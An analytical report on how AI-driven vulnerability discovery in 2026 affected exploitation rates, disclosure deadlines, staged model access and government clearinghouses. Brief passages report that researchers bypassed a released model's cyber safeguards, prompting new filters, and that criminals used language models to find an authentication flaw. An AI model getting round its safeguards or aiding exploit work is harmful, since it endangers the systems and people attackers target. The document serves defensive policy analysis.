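On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that, as far as the company knew, no AI developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. On 9 June, sooner than that statement suggested, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of this class, to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with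 fewer safeguards.

### Eighteen days under export controls

On the evening of 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* attributes the order to Amazon researchers' discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The importance of this bypass is disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. The company also concedes that no developer can currently make safeguards impossible to bypass. The government's letter did not detail its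 concern, so outsiders have heard mostly Anthropic's side.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the group at around 100 organisations. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Anthropic had added filters that block most uses of the bypass but also make the models refuse harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to models that could affect national security.

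In principle, the order was a small test of Kei's prediction. If it was right, holders who feared the new models should have felt less pressure to use their zero-days from 12 June until the end of the month. But attacks that are later detected use only about eight zero-days a month, so an 18-day gap would include about five, too few to reveal a change. Anthropic's other models, presumably including Mythos Preview, also stayed available, so defenders could keep searching for vulnerabilities.

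Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered qualifying security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1 and its successors. Glasswing's members moved into one of these tiers. Access now widens gradually, so there are fewer specific dates after which to look for a rush.

### How long the head start lasted

Glasswing's partners had exclusive access to Anthropic's new class of model for nine weeks after the announcement, and for longer on hacking tasks, since Fable 5 won't do those. But a competing model, GPT-5.5, was on general release a little over two weeks after the announcement. The security company Forescout reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found it comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities.

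That is much shorter than the four months suggested by the break-in at Hugging Face, and much shorter than Anthropic expected on 2 June, when it thought many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. But the comparison covers only finding flaws. Mythos Preview stood out at least as much for turning flaws into working exploits, so its lead there may have lasted longer. A Chinese company, 360 Security Technology, launched a rival platform in late June. The chief executive of a British security firm told ITPro that the platform "mirrors Mythos", but he cited no tests.

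Two weeks is too short to fix thousands of flaws. Many of the flaws that partners found in April must therefore still have been unfixed when people outside the programme got a model that could also find them.

The short lead also means that any rush based on fear of an unknown model should have been strongest in the first few weeks. In early April, a foreign intelligence service without Mythos Preview could only guess how many of its secrets the model would find. By the end of the month, it could run GPT-5.5 on the same products and get a rough answer. The search would run on OpenAI's computers, where the company might notice what the model had found. But a service that took that risk and learned that GPT-5.5 missed its secrets would have had less reason to hurry.

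Later leads may be harder to measure. ITPro has since reported that Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time the company had left the institute out.

### What a rush would look like

Attack counts can rise for several reasons, which leave different patterns.

| Cause | Attacks on unpatched flaws | Attacks on patched flaws | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
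| Holders hurry to use old secrets | Jump soon after an announcement | Little change | Fall below the usual level |
| Attackers copy patches faster | Little change | Rise, and start sooner after a patch | Stay high |
| Attackers find new flaws with AI | Rise as the tools spread | Little change | Stay high or keep rising |
| Defenders notice more attacks | Rise | Rise | Stay high, with more old attacks coming to light |

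The drop in later months is the most distinctive sign of a rush, because a secret used up in May is no longer available in September. Suppose attackers normally use 8 zero-days a month, and an announcement leads them to use an extra 24 over the next three months that they would otherwise have used in the following nine. The count doubles to 16 a month and then falls to about 5. Finding more flaws with AI would not, by itself, cause that fall.

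All four causes probably contributed in 2026, so real data will mix these patterns. The number of victims per exploit can help separate the causes, because a holder in a hurry should suddenly use one exploit on many more targets, as happened with Microsoft Exchange in 2021.

### Up 10%, 34% or "almost 100%"

The published figures for 2026 seem inconsistent on whether attacks increased much. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its own catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous half-year. Published vulnerabilities (CVEs) grew by 45% over the same period, so attackers were using a smaller share of them.

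Google's report of 30 September sounds far more alarming. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives averages of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. That is an increase of about 70%, although the article's summary line puts it at almost 100%.

Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) falls between the two, with 215 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, up 34% from a year earlier.

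| Count | Flaws included | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity, first half of 2026 | Any age, newly added to VulnCheck's catalogue | Previous half-year | 495, up 10% |
| Recorded Future, first half of 2026 | Any age, under active attack | Same half of 2025 | 215, up 34% |
| Google in Woollacott, January to August 2026 | Disclosed and exploited within the period | Monthly average for 2025 | 18 a month, up about 70% |

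VulnCheck adds a flaw to its list when evidence of an attack first appears, however old the flaw is. Of the 495 flaws it added, 148 had been public for more than a year. Google's count, as Greig describes it, covers only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited during the eight months, so a rise in new disclosures affects it much more than VulnCheck's. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

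Most of the disagreement disappears when the increases are expressed as numbers of flaws. VulnCheck's 10% is about 45 more flaws than in the previous half-year, Google's extra 7.5 a month is also 45 over six months, and Recorded Future's increase is 54. The percentages differ so much mainly because VulnCheck starts from a far larger total. The match is partly luck, since the companies use different comparison periods and may not be counting the same flaws. But the figures are compatible with a real increase of roughly 50 exploited flaws per half-year, which is noticeable but far smaller than the growth in disclosures.

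Attacks were also rising before these releases. Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. An increase in 2026 may just continue that trend.

### Before and after publication

If attackers rushed to use flaws they had been keeping secret, more flaws should have been attacked before anyone could patch them. In VulnCheck's data, that group shrank. In the first half of 2026, 23.43% of its known exploited vulnerabilities had evidence of attacks on or before the day the CVE was published, down from 28.93% in 2025. That is 116 flaws, compared with about 130 in the previous half-year if the share was steady through 2025.

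In the first half of 2026, more flaws were attacked soon after they were published. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 75 flaws with the first evidence of attack between a day and a month after publication, compared with 80 in all of 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

Faster copying of patches would produce this pattern. A larger supply of new flaws would also produce it, up to a point, because more of the flaws available to attackers would be recent. But first-month attacks ran almost 90% above their 2025 average, an increase about twice the growth in CVEs, so supply alone probably doesn't explain the change.

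Google's figures are less reassuring. Its average rose from 8 zero-days a month in 2025 to 11 a month from January to August 2026. Attacks on known flaws grew faster, from about 2.5 a month to 7. Zero-days still account for 40% of the combined increase, although Woollacott calls their rise marginal.

The increase probably wasn't due to chance. If the true rate were still 8 zero-days a month, we would expect about 64 over eight months, and random variation would usually keep the total between 48 and 80. Google's average implies about 88. However, this range assumes that zero-days occur independently, and one campaign can use several together, which makes totals vary more.

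VulnCheck and Google can both be right. A third of VulnCheck's KEVs are in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and many of those are in WordPress plugins. Few intelligence services would save a plugin flaw for a war. If they had used ten extra secret flaws in the spring, the change would have been hard to see in VulnCheck's total but quite visible in Google's. The cut-offs also differ, since Google checks whether attacks began before the patch and VulnCheck checks whether they began before the CVE was published, which can be a different date.

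### Looking for April

An average over eight months can't show whether zero-day attacks jumped after 7 April or had been rising since January. Half-year figures have a similar problem, because more than half of the period came before the announcement. If zero-day use had risen by 50% on 7 April and stayed there, the half-year total would have risen by only about 23%.

Quarterly figures are more useful. Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 new high- and critical-severity CVEs in the second quarter, which began six days before the announcement. That was twice as many as a year earlier, but the number of newly exploited flaws held roughly steady at 40. A large rush to exploit flaws should have raised that number if it was detected quickly.

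Cisco Talos (2026) describes 13% growth in known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) as fairly flat apart from "a small April spike". The timing fits Kei's prediction, but a KEV list records when someone confirmed an attack. That may be well after the attack happened, so some of the flaws in the spike could have been under attack since winter. The spike would be stronger evidence for the prediction if most of its flaws were zero-days whose first known use came after 7 April.

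The summer figures suggest more attacks but don't clearly show more use of old secrets. Forescout counted 54 zero-days in the first half of the year, or 9 a month. If Google's count also averaged 9 a month through June, it would have needed about 17 in each of July and August to reach its eight-month average. The two companies probably don't count the same incidents, so this is weak evidence at best.

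Recorded Future's *July 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) reports 85 high-impact flaws for July, 44% more than in June. Of the 81 in its published table, 41 have CVE numbers from before 2026, including one from 2008. Attackers were reviving publicly known flaws in old routers and cameras, which doesn't require a stockpile of secret flaws.

### One exploited flaw out of 126

Project Glasswing allows a more direct test. If intelligence services secretly knew about some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, and hurried to use them before the patches came out, investigators should find attacks that exploited those flaws.

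Garrity traced 126 published CVEs to the programme's more than 23,000 findings, and only one was confirmed to have been exploited. Of 1,061 flaws found with various AI tools, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Some of those attacks may have begun only after the flaws were public, so the attackers were not necessarily using flaws they had kept secret.

This is mild evidence against a large rush, at least in the software where fixes came first. But 126 is about half a percent of the findings. A service that holds one of the others still has a working exploit, and if it used that exploit in April, defenders may not know what to look for. Garrity also found that Anthropic's public list of findings still had only its original 1,611 entries and that more than 150 findings had passed the company's own disclosure deadline, a delay that leaves researchers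 with little to check.

Garrity concludes that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. That is fair for mass attacks that exploit flaws found by AI, which his data cover well. His data are much weaker on spies who quietly bring forward operations they had been saving.

### Spies are noticed late

Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its annual zero-day counts change as investigators discover past incidents. Axelrod and Iliev cited an average of 312 days before an operation is noticed. At that average, an operation that began on the day of the Glasswing announcement would come to light in February 2027.

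Late discoveries could reverse VulnCheck's result. If investigators learned that attackers had used just 27 more of the catalogued flaws before those flaws were published, the share would return to its 2025 level. The 2025 figure may rise too, but investigators have had longer to find that year's attacks.

Better reporting has the opposite effect. More people are looking for attacks and publishing what they find, and new contributors and decoys can make a catalogue grow even if attackers do nothing different. In VulnCheck's data, 79 sources were the first to report at least one exploited flaw. The company's own decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, of which CISA had listed only 12.

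Decoys are also poor at catching the people Kei was worried about. Recorded Future found evidence of attacks before publication for 23 flaws in the first half of the year, and decoys recorded early activity for 20. An attacker scanning the whole internet will hit decoys, but an intelligence service breaking into one ministry probably won't, unless it has stopped caring about exposure. A count of early attacks could therefore rise because there are more decoys, yet completely miss a rush by careful spies to use secret flaws.

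### Attackers with AI of their own

AI gave attackers new secrets while it threatened their old ones. In May, for example, Google reported an exploit that criminals had built with AI. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, the group used language models to find a logic error in a popular open-source administration tool. The error let an attacker get past two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require after a password.

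The code did what its programmer intended, but the programmer had trusted something that an attacker could exploit. Automated testing tools that wait for a crash are bad at finding such mistakes, so the flaw might have lasted for years without AI. The Next Web adds that the group had a record of mass attacks, and that Google does not believe the group used Google's model, Gemini.

The criminals had just found this flaw with AI, so they were not rushing to use up an old secret. In a simple count of zero-days, however, the case looks the same as a rush, because the flaw was unpatched and came to light a month after the Glasswing announcement. If AI helped attackers find even three such flaws a month, that would account for the whole increase in Google's zero-day average.

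Defenders' discoveries can also lead to attacks. Greig reports that a security company's AI agent had found the BeyondTrust flaw that six groups were soon exploiting. Microsoft's September updates gave attackers many more patches to study, fixing nearly 1,000 flaws, a record according to CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), the daily bulletin of Austria's computer emergency team. The same bulletin mentions an anonymous researcher who published an exploit for an unpatched flaw in Microsoft Defender just after the updates came out, making a zero-day available to everyone for reasons unrelated to stockpiles.

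The evidence so far suggests that faster use of disclosed flaws explains much of the growth in attacks, and that no large, conspicuous rush to use secret flaws followed the April announcement. A smaller or less visible rush could still have happened. Even if every extra zero-day in Google's count were an old secret, there would be only about 24 of them in eight months, across all the world's states, vendors and criminals. Some of the increase almost certainly had other causes.

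### Data that would settle it

The most useful single figure would be the number of zero-days by month of first known use, rather than by month of report. Companies would have to revise it for at least a year. They would also need several months of data on either side of each announcement, because a rise from 8 zero-days one month to 11 the next is well within normal variation. A rise from 40 in the five months before an announcement to 55 in the five months after would be much harder to attribute to chance.

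Researchers could compare products that Glasswing's partners searched with products that nobody searched. Suppose zero-day attacks on the searched products rose from 4 a month to 8, while attacks on the others rose from 4 to 5. General trends in attacks and reporting should affect both groups, so they would explain about one of the four extra attacks. The other three could come from attackers rushing to use vulnerabilities they already held before the partners found them, or from attackers finding new ones with AI, since software that models search well for defenders is also software they search well for attackers.

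Investigators would need to know how old each exploit was to tell those two explanations apart. An exploit that appears in a few careful operations in 2025 and then against hundreds of targets in April 2026 was an old secret whose holder stopped being careful. An exploit with no earlier trace and signs of AI in its code is more likely to be new. But the lack of an earlier trace is weak evidence, because a stockpiled exploit may never have been used before.

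As Anthropic publishes the flaws behind its hashes, security companies can search their stored records for earlier attacks that used them, as Amazon did after PHP2Shell. If those attacks clustered between 7 April and the release of each patch, with few in the months before, that would be the strongest public evidence of a rush. If the records contained almost no such attacks, that would suggest that Mythos Preview and the intelligence services had mostly found different flaws, or that the services had decided to wait.

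Governments could answer part of the question directly, because each knows whether it moved any operations forward in April. The classified report on retained flaws that US intelligence agencies already send to Congress could include the number of these flaws that agencies first used each quarter.

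## How to stage disclosure and release

Staged disclosure means releasing knowledge of a flaw or a capability to successive groups in a planned order. An AI company whose model finds thousands of flaws needs to stage disclosure because it can't keep them all secret until every machine is safe, and publishing them all at once would help attackers. Whoever plans this decides how long makers get to write a fix, how many partners hear early, what the public learns and when, and who else may use the model.

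### What a deadline does

Most people who report a flaw give the maker a deadline and publish the flaw if the maker misses it. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and their co-authors studied the economics of this practice in the 2000s. A deadline gets makers to fix flaws faster, but publication exposes users who have not patched.

Software makers are slow to fix flaws partly because most of the damage from delay falls on their customers. Suppose a fix costs the maker 100 if programmers leave other work to finish it in 30 days, and 20 if they finish it in 90. While the flaw is open, customers expect to lose 2 a day, and the maker loses a tenth of that in sales. The slow fix costs the maker 38 in total and the fast one 106, so the maker chooses the slow one. If we count customers' full losses instead of the maker's lost sales, the slow fix costs 200 and the fast one 160.

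Now the finder threatens to publish after 30 days. If publication would cost the maker another 80 in lost business, the slow fix costs it 118 in total, so it chooses the fast one. The maker and its customers together save 40, and the finder never has to carry out the threat.

But some makers can't fix a flaw in 30 days. Every attacker can then learn of the flaw from the publication, and customers' losses might rise from 2 a day to 20 for the remaining 60 days, adding 1,080 losses. With these numbers, the deadline is worth setting only if the chance of missing it is below about 4%.

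Faster rediscovery makes the deadline much more attractive. If other people are likely to find the flaw anyway, customers might lose 10 a day instead of 2 while the finder waits quietly. Meeting the deadline then prevents 520 in losses and missing it adds only 600, so the finder can accept up to a 46% chance of a miss. But AI also makes publication more harmful, because attackers can turn a description into an exploit within hours. If losses after publication were 50 a day, the acceptable chance of a miss would fall to 18%.

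### From 90 days to 30

For years, the usual disclosure deadline was 90 days. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut it to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others, starting with reports sent from January 2027. According to 凤凰网's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic made the change because the 90-day limit was based on the assumptions that a flaw could stay private for a long time and that a second researcher was unlikely to find it. In the timing models' terms, Anthropic thinks persistence has fallen.

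Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows several exceptions to its usual deadline. A software maker that is progressing toward a fix can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days, with a possible 7 more. Anthropic can also adjust the deadline when a fix is exceptionally complex, and 凤凰网 mentions flaws in critical infrastructure and technical standards as likely cases.

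Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in Google's and other companies' products, is moving to the same limit more slowly. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that the team will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. Makers therefore have more than a year to prepare for the 30-day limit. Both policies will be in force for most of 2027, which should give some evidence of how often makers miss a 30-day deadline. The comparison will be imperfect because Anthropic mostly reports flaws in open-source projects, while many of Project Zero's reports go to large companies.

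Software makers are the main objectors to disclosure deadlines. Tech Brew describes a 2015 dispute in which Google held Microsoft to a 90-day limit and published a flaw over Microsoft's objections. Anthropic's 14-day extension should prevent most disputes of that kind, where a fix is nearly ready. It helps less when a volunteer maintainer has 40 reports waiting, because the threat of bad publicity doesn't give him more time to work on them.

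Many maintainers may be in that position. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, so the unpatched 88% is not the share that will miss a deadline. That share is still far above the 4% that the first version of the example could tolerate, and probably above 46%. Anthropic is giving maintainers 30 extra days for serious flaws that have already passed the old limit. From 1 January it plans to publish whatever is still unfixed, which could reveal many unfixed flaws to attackers in the same month.

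### How many people to tell

Partners who hear about a flaw early can protect their own systems and customers, but any of them may leak it. If each partner independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it each week, the chance of at least one leak among n partners over t weeks is 1 − 0.995^(nt). The 0.5% rate is illustrative, since nobody has measured it.

| | 4 weeks | 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 partners | 21% | 54% |
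| 40 partners | 55% | 93% |

In this formula, partners and weeks affect the risk only through their product. Shortening the deadline from the old 90 days (about 13 weeks) to the new limit of about four weeks therefore lets a finder tell about three times as many partners at the same risk.

Sharing the model with only a small group leaves everyone outside it undefended. If the 12 partners make the software on 60% of the machines that matter, nobody with the new model is looking for flaws in the software on the other 40%. Attackers who get a similar model later will find the easiest targets there.

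Each extra partner adds less risk as the group grows, because a leak is already likely. Over four weeks, a 13th partner raises the chance of a leak by 1.6 percentage points and a 41st by 0.9. A middle-sized group can therefore be the worst choice, since it will probably leak while most defenders are still outside it. A finder that can't keep the group very small should consider a much larger group and a much shorter embargo.

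Partners don't all need to know the same things. A company that uses Claude Mythos Preview to search its own product for flaws can keep the results to itself, and a leak would expose only that product's flaws. Partners in Project Glasswing asked for confidentiality agreements at the start, according to Tech Brew, and Anthropic later loosened them so that important findings could spread more widely. Wider sharing helps other companies that use the same code, but it also means more people could leak each finding.

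Organisations need resources as well as admission. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom pointed out that many organisations lack the money and computing infrastructure that strong security models require. Anthropic covered part of the cost with up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

### Announcing before the fix

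Anthropic announced Project Glasswing when nearly all the flaws it had found were still unpatched. It described three that software makers had already patched and withheld the details of most others. Announcing early helped Anthropic recruit more partners and warn other defenders that they would soon have more patches to install, but it also alerted everyone who held a secret flaw that those patches were coming. Anthropic could have waited for the first large group of patches, but dozens of organisations already knew about the model, so the secret might not have lasted.

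An early announcement is also hard to check. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity found it odd that Anthropic spoke of thousands of serious flaws but publicly named only one CVE in its research.

About a week after it reports a flaw, Project Zero publicly announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. This early notice, which it introduced in 2025, is meant for companies that build on someone else's code. A phone maker that uses another firm's graphics driver has to add the driver maker's fix to its own software before its customers are protected, and it can plan for that if it knows a fix is coming.

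In 2025, a notice that someone had reported a flaw gave attackers very little help. It helps them more now, since the OCaml experiment suggests that AI agents can find a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerns, but how much more depends on the product. Everyone assumes that Windows contains undiscovered flaws, so a notice about one hardly narrows the search. If the notice concerns a library of 5,000 lines that few people have examined, an attacker knows almost exactly where to look. Project Zero's approach still makes sense for large products that many other companies build on. For a small library, a private message to the companies that use it would provide most of the benefit with less risk.

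### One fix at a time or many together

Some makers release each fix when it is ready, while others save them for a monthly date. Customers like a fixed date because they can test everything at once and schedule the interruption. Suppose they take 20 days to install a patch that arrives alone and 10 days to install a monthly batch, and that a finished fix waits an average of 15 days for the monthly release. Suppose also that a flaw carries a risk of 1 a day before its fix is released and 10 a day from then until the fix is installed. The total risk per flaw is then 200 with single releases (20 × 10) and 115 with monthly batches (15 × 1 + 10 × 10).

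The batch is better here because attackers learn from patches, so the risk is greatest in the days after release. Rediscovery raises the risk during the 15-day wait, and single releases become better once an unpublished flaw carries a risk of more than about 6.7 a day. Single releases are also better for browsers and other products that update themselves, because customers don't have to schedule the updates.

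A company can sometimes avoid the choice by making every update quicker. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the CVE Program's forum that frequent releases keep fixes from piling up. He said engineers can spend longer arguing about whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. About 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them.

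Finders face a similar choice about how fast to send reports to makers. *Policy Pulse* notes that open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and Anthropic promises in its policy to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. Slower reporting spares the maintainer but leaves more flaws open in the meantime, when someone else may find them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 findings that makers had patched before Anthropic told them. In those cases a friendly finder or the maker itself had found the flaw, but an attacker could just as well have found it.

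The obvious compromise is to send maintainers the worst flaws first. That requires good severity ratings, and Claude's don't separate the flaws very well. Garrity reports that, among findings both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. If nearly every flaw is rated urgent, maintainers can't use the ratings to decide where to start. Anthropic has outside security firms check many of the findings, which improves the ratings but takes time.

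### How much to publish

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a public ledger that lists the hashes of the company's findings and reveals more about each one in stages. Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the maker, the public sees only the hash and a date. The severity ratings appear after Anthropic sends the report, and the name of the project and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then calculate the hash of the published report and check that it matches the entry.

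Attackers learn very little from the ledger beyond how many flaws Anthropic has found and how quickly it reports them. Even someone who knows about the same flaw can't recognise its entry, because the hash depends on the exact wording of the report.

The ledger is useful to outsiders only if Anthropic keeps it current. Garrity complained in June that it still showed the same 27 fixed flaws almost three weeks after its launch. Ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and another 168 were about to. The first update, in late August, listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

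Anthropic later updated the ledger in October and November, so the complaint about neglect is now much weaker. The November update also lowered three totals that had been too high because many reported findings were duplicates. It is a good sign that Anthropic published the correction.

A more lasting weakness is that the ledger covers only the findings Anthropic chooses to enter. In November it had 7,349 entries, while the company's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Between late May and early November, Anthropic's models produced about 15,000 new candidates, and the company sent maintainers about 3,500 reports. Some candidates are duplicates or mistakes, but outside firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they reviewed. The 30-day deadline starts only when Anthropic sends a report. If a flaw waits eight months for a human reviewer and is then fixed in 30 days, it has been open for nine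 months, instead of the eleven it might have taken under the longer deadline.

After a patch comes out, Anthropic will normally wait 30 days before it publishes full technical details, compared with 45 under the old policy. The wait gives users time to install the patch. Garrity objected that the old policy contradicted itself, because Anthropic also promised in it to share details as soon as a patch was out. The new policy still contains both statements. Anthropic may mean that it will publish a short notice with the patch and the full analysis a month later, but stating this in the policy would help maintainers.

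The month of silence protects users less than it once did. The PaperCut attacker used AI agents to turn a patch into a working exploit in under four hours, without any published analysis. Silence still slows attackers who only copy finished exploits, but it also deprives defenders of details they need to recognise an attack in their records. On the day of the patch, a finder could publish the traces an attack leaves and hold back the instructions for carrying one out.

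### When to give more people the model

Companies can also stage access to the model that finds the flaws. Anthropic first gave chosen partners access and later let other vetted security professionals apply, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). OpenAI's trusted-access scheme restricted only GPT-5.5-Cyber, while anyone could use GPT-5.5.

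OpenAI's approach reaches far more defenders, including small companies that nobody would invite into a partnership. It also gives attackers the general model at the same time, so its safety depends largely on whether the model's safeguards hold. Anthropic's approach gives a few defenders a head start, but the company chooses which ones.

Restricting access to a model is most useful while attackers have nothing comparable. Once another company sells a similar model to everyone, the restriction mainly keeps out defenders who follow the rules. A developer should therefore plan to widen access when rival models catch up, instead of on a date fixed in advance. If rival models find flaws equally well but are worse at writing exploits, the developer can release the ability to find flaws and keep restricting the ability to write exploits.

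Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement to give the US government early access to AI models with advanced hacking abilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models it covers. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence.

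Thirty days is a long time in this field. A little over two weeks after the April announcement, a rival's model comparable to Mythos Preview at finding flaws was on general release. If the government had taken its full 30 days first, and the rival had kept to its schedule, Glasswing's partners would have had no head start. The government could use the month to test its own networks and its retained flaws. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, and *Policy Pulse* objects that the order normalizes advance notice to governments but not to defenders.

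The order also directs CISA to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including such models where appropriate. Small partner groups leave out these organisations, which would probably benefit more from someone to install their patches than from a model that finds more flaws.

### Gold Eagle

The same order created a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, which the White House launched in mid-July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. It is supposed to collect reports, remove duplicates, confirm which flaws are real and get patches to the operators who need them most. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make them.

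A shared list could save a lot of work. Williams told the CVE Program's forum that companies find a flaw themselves and then receive reports of the same flaw from outsiders months later. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked findings and removed duplicates before anything reached maintainers.

She is sceptical about most of the rest. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she argues that the clearinghouse can prevent duplicate searches only among its own participants, because researchers elsewhere will keep searching what they like. It also can't give a hospital, a bank and a federal agency one order of priorities that suits all three. She also shares the worry that attackers would try to steal the whole collection.

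Other experts doubt that it is needed. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies are already doing the work well, and that CISA should take the lead if the government is involved. At least three private schemes began at about the same time. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, the company behind one of them, expects people to keep reporting flaws to the maker first, but he sees a role for the government in telling operators about flaws and how to respond.

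Reports go in through a system run by CERT/CC, and Moussouris said the centre did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size. If reports wait there for weeks, Gold Eagle adds a delay and another copy of each flaw's details without protecting anyone. Companies also want to know whether they could be sued over what they share. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, advised them to check whether a 2015 law on sharing threat information covers them, and warned that the law was due to expire on 30 September.

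Some of these problems would shrink if Gold Eagle focused on patches instead of unpatched flaws. It could tell thousands of small utilities which of this month's patches to install first without needing a secret database, and the government knows more than most companies about which systems foreign states are targeting.

### Finding shared exploits without showing them

States could also agree to disclose some of the software flaws they keep secret. A flaw that two rivals both know is less valuable as a secret, because either can use it against the other and neither can count on it staying secret. But the rivals can't simply compare lists, because each would have to show the other its best exploits. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to identify the flaws both sides hold without revealing any others.

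The procedure has five steps:

1. Each state describes each of its flaws in a standard form, giving the type of mistake, the affected product and the name of the faulty function. It turns the description into a hash.
2. The states work out the size of the largest stockpile. Those with fewer flaws add random entries until all the lists are equally long.
3. For every entry, a state also supplies two secret codes, one meaning "nobody else has this" and the other "somebody does".
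4. The states' computers compare the lists through multi-party computation, a method that calculates a result from several secret inputs without any participant seeing the others'.
5. One of the two codes comes out for each entry. All the states see the codes, but only the state that supplied them knows what they mean.

Each state therefore learns which of its flaws another state also holds. It doesn't learn which state that is, unless only two take part, and it learns nothing about flaws it doesn't have. In tests by Reinhold and colleagues, a comparison took 31 minutes for five states with up to 500 flaws each and over eight hours for 15 states with 1,000 flaws, which is still fast enough for diplomacy.

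The procedure leaks a little information, because the length of the lists shows how large the biggest stockpile is. If two states take part and one has padded its list, that state knows exactly how many flaws the other submitted. The states could avoid this by agreeing on a generous fixed length.

Describing flaws is harder than comparing them. If two teams name the faulty function differently, their hashes won't match and each will think that only it knows the flaw. Reinhold and colleagues accept such misses because they are less harmful than a false match, which might lead a state to give up a flaw that nobody else had. They recommend testing how often experts independently write the same description, because that will determine how much of the overlap the system can find.

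Nothing forces a state to report a flaw after a match, and the match gives it a reason to cheat, because it now knows that the other state may tell the maker at any time. The deadline example was similar, in that a holder used its secret on occasions it would otherwise have let pass. Suppose each state gets 6 if both report the flaw at once. A state that attacks first and then reports gets 3 more, and its victim loses 4.

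| | B reports at once | B attacks first |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports at once** | 6, 6 | 2, 9 |
| **A attacks first** | 9, 2 | 5, 5 |

A and B each gain by attacking first, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of 6. An agreement could reduce the temptation by requiring each state to report a match within a day, because few attacks are worth making at such short notice. Since both states know the flaw, each could later check whether a patch had appeared.

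States can also cheat by leaving out their best exploits and submitting only those they are ready to lose. The computation can't detect this, but the other side is no worse off than it would be without the agreement. Submitting flaws a state doesn't hold is more harmful. Reinhold and colleagues discuss this for an earlier prototype, where a state might enter clever guesses about rare software, or claim a flaw so that another state gives that flaw up. Their final design stops participants from copying one another's entries or testing guesses in private, but it doesn't require proof that a state has what it enters.

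AI makes such guessing easier. A state could submit thousands of unconfirmed reports from a model and see which ones match. It could infer from a match that the flaw is probably real and that a rival thinks it worth keeping. The states could limit the number of entries, or require each state to keep evidence that a neutral inspector could examine later.

The possible benefit also grows as AI helps states find more flaws. If a product has 1,000 usable flaws and two states have each found 50 at random, they can expect to have 2.5 in common. If each has found 400, they can expect 160. But software makers with the same models will also be finding those flaws, so the system would help most with products whose makers aren't searching. One drawback is that a state that gets no match learns that its secret is safer than it thought, at least from the other participants, and may hold it for longer.

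### Telling everyone early or waiting for the patches

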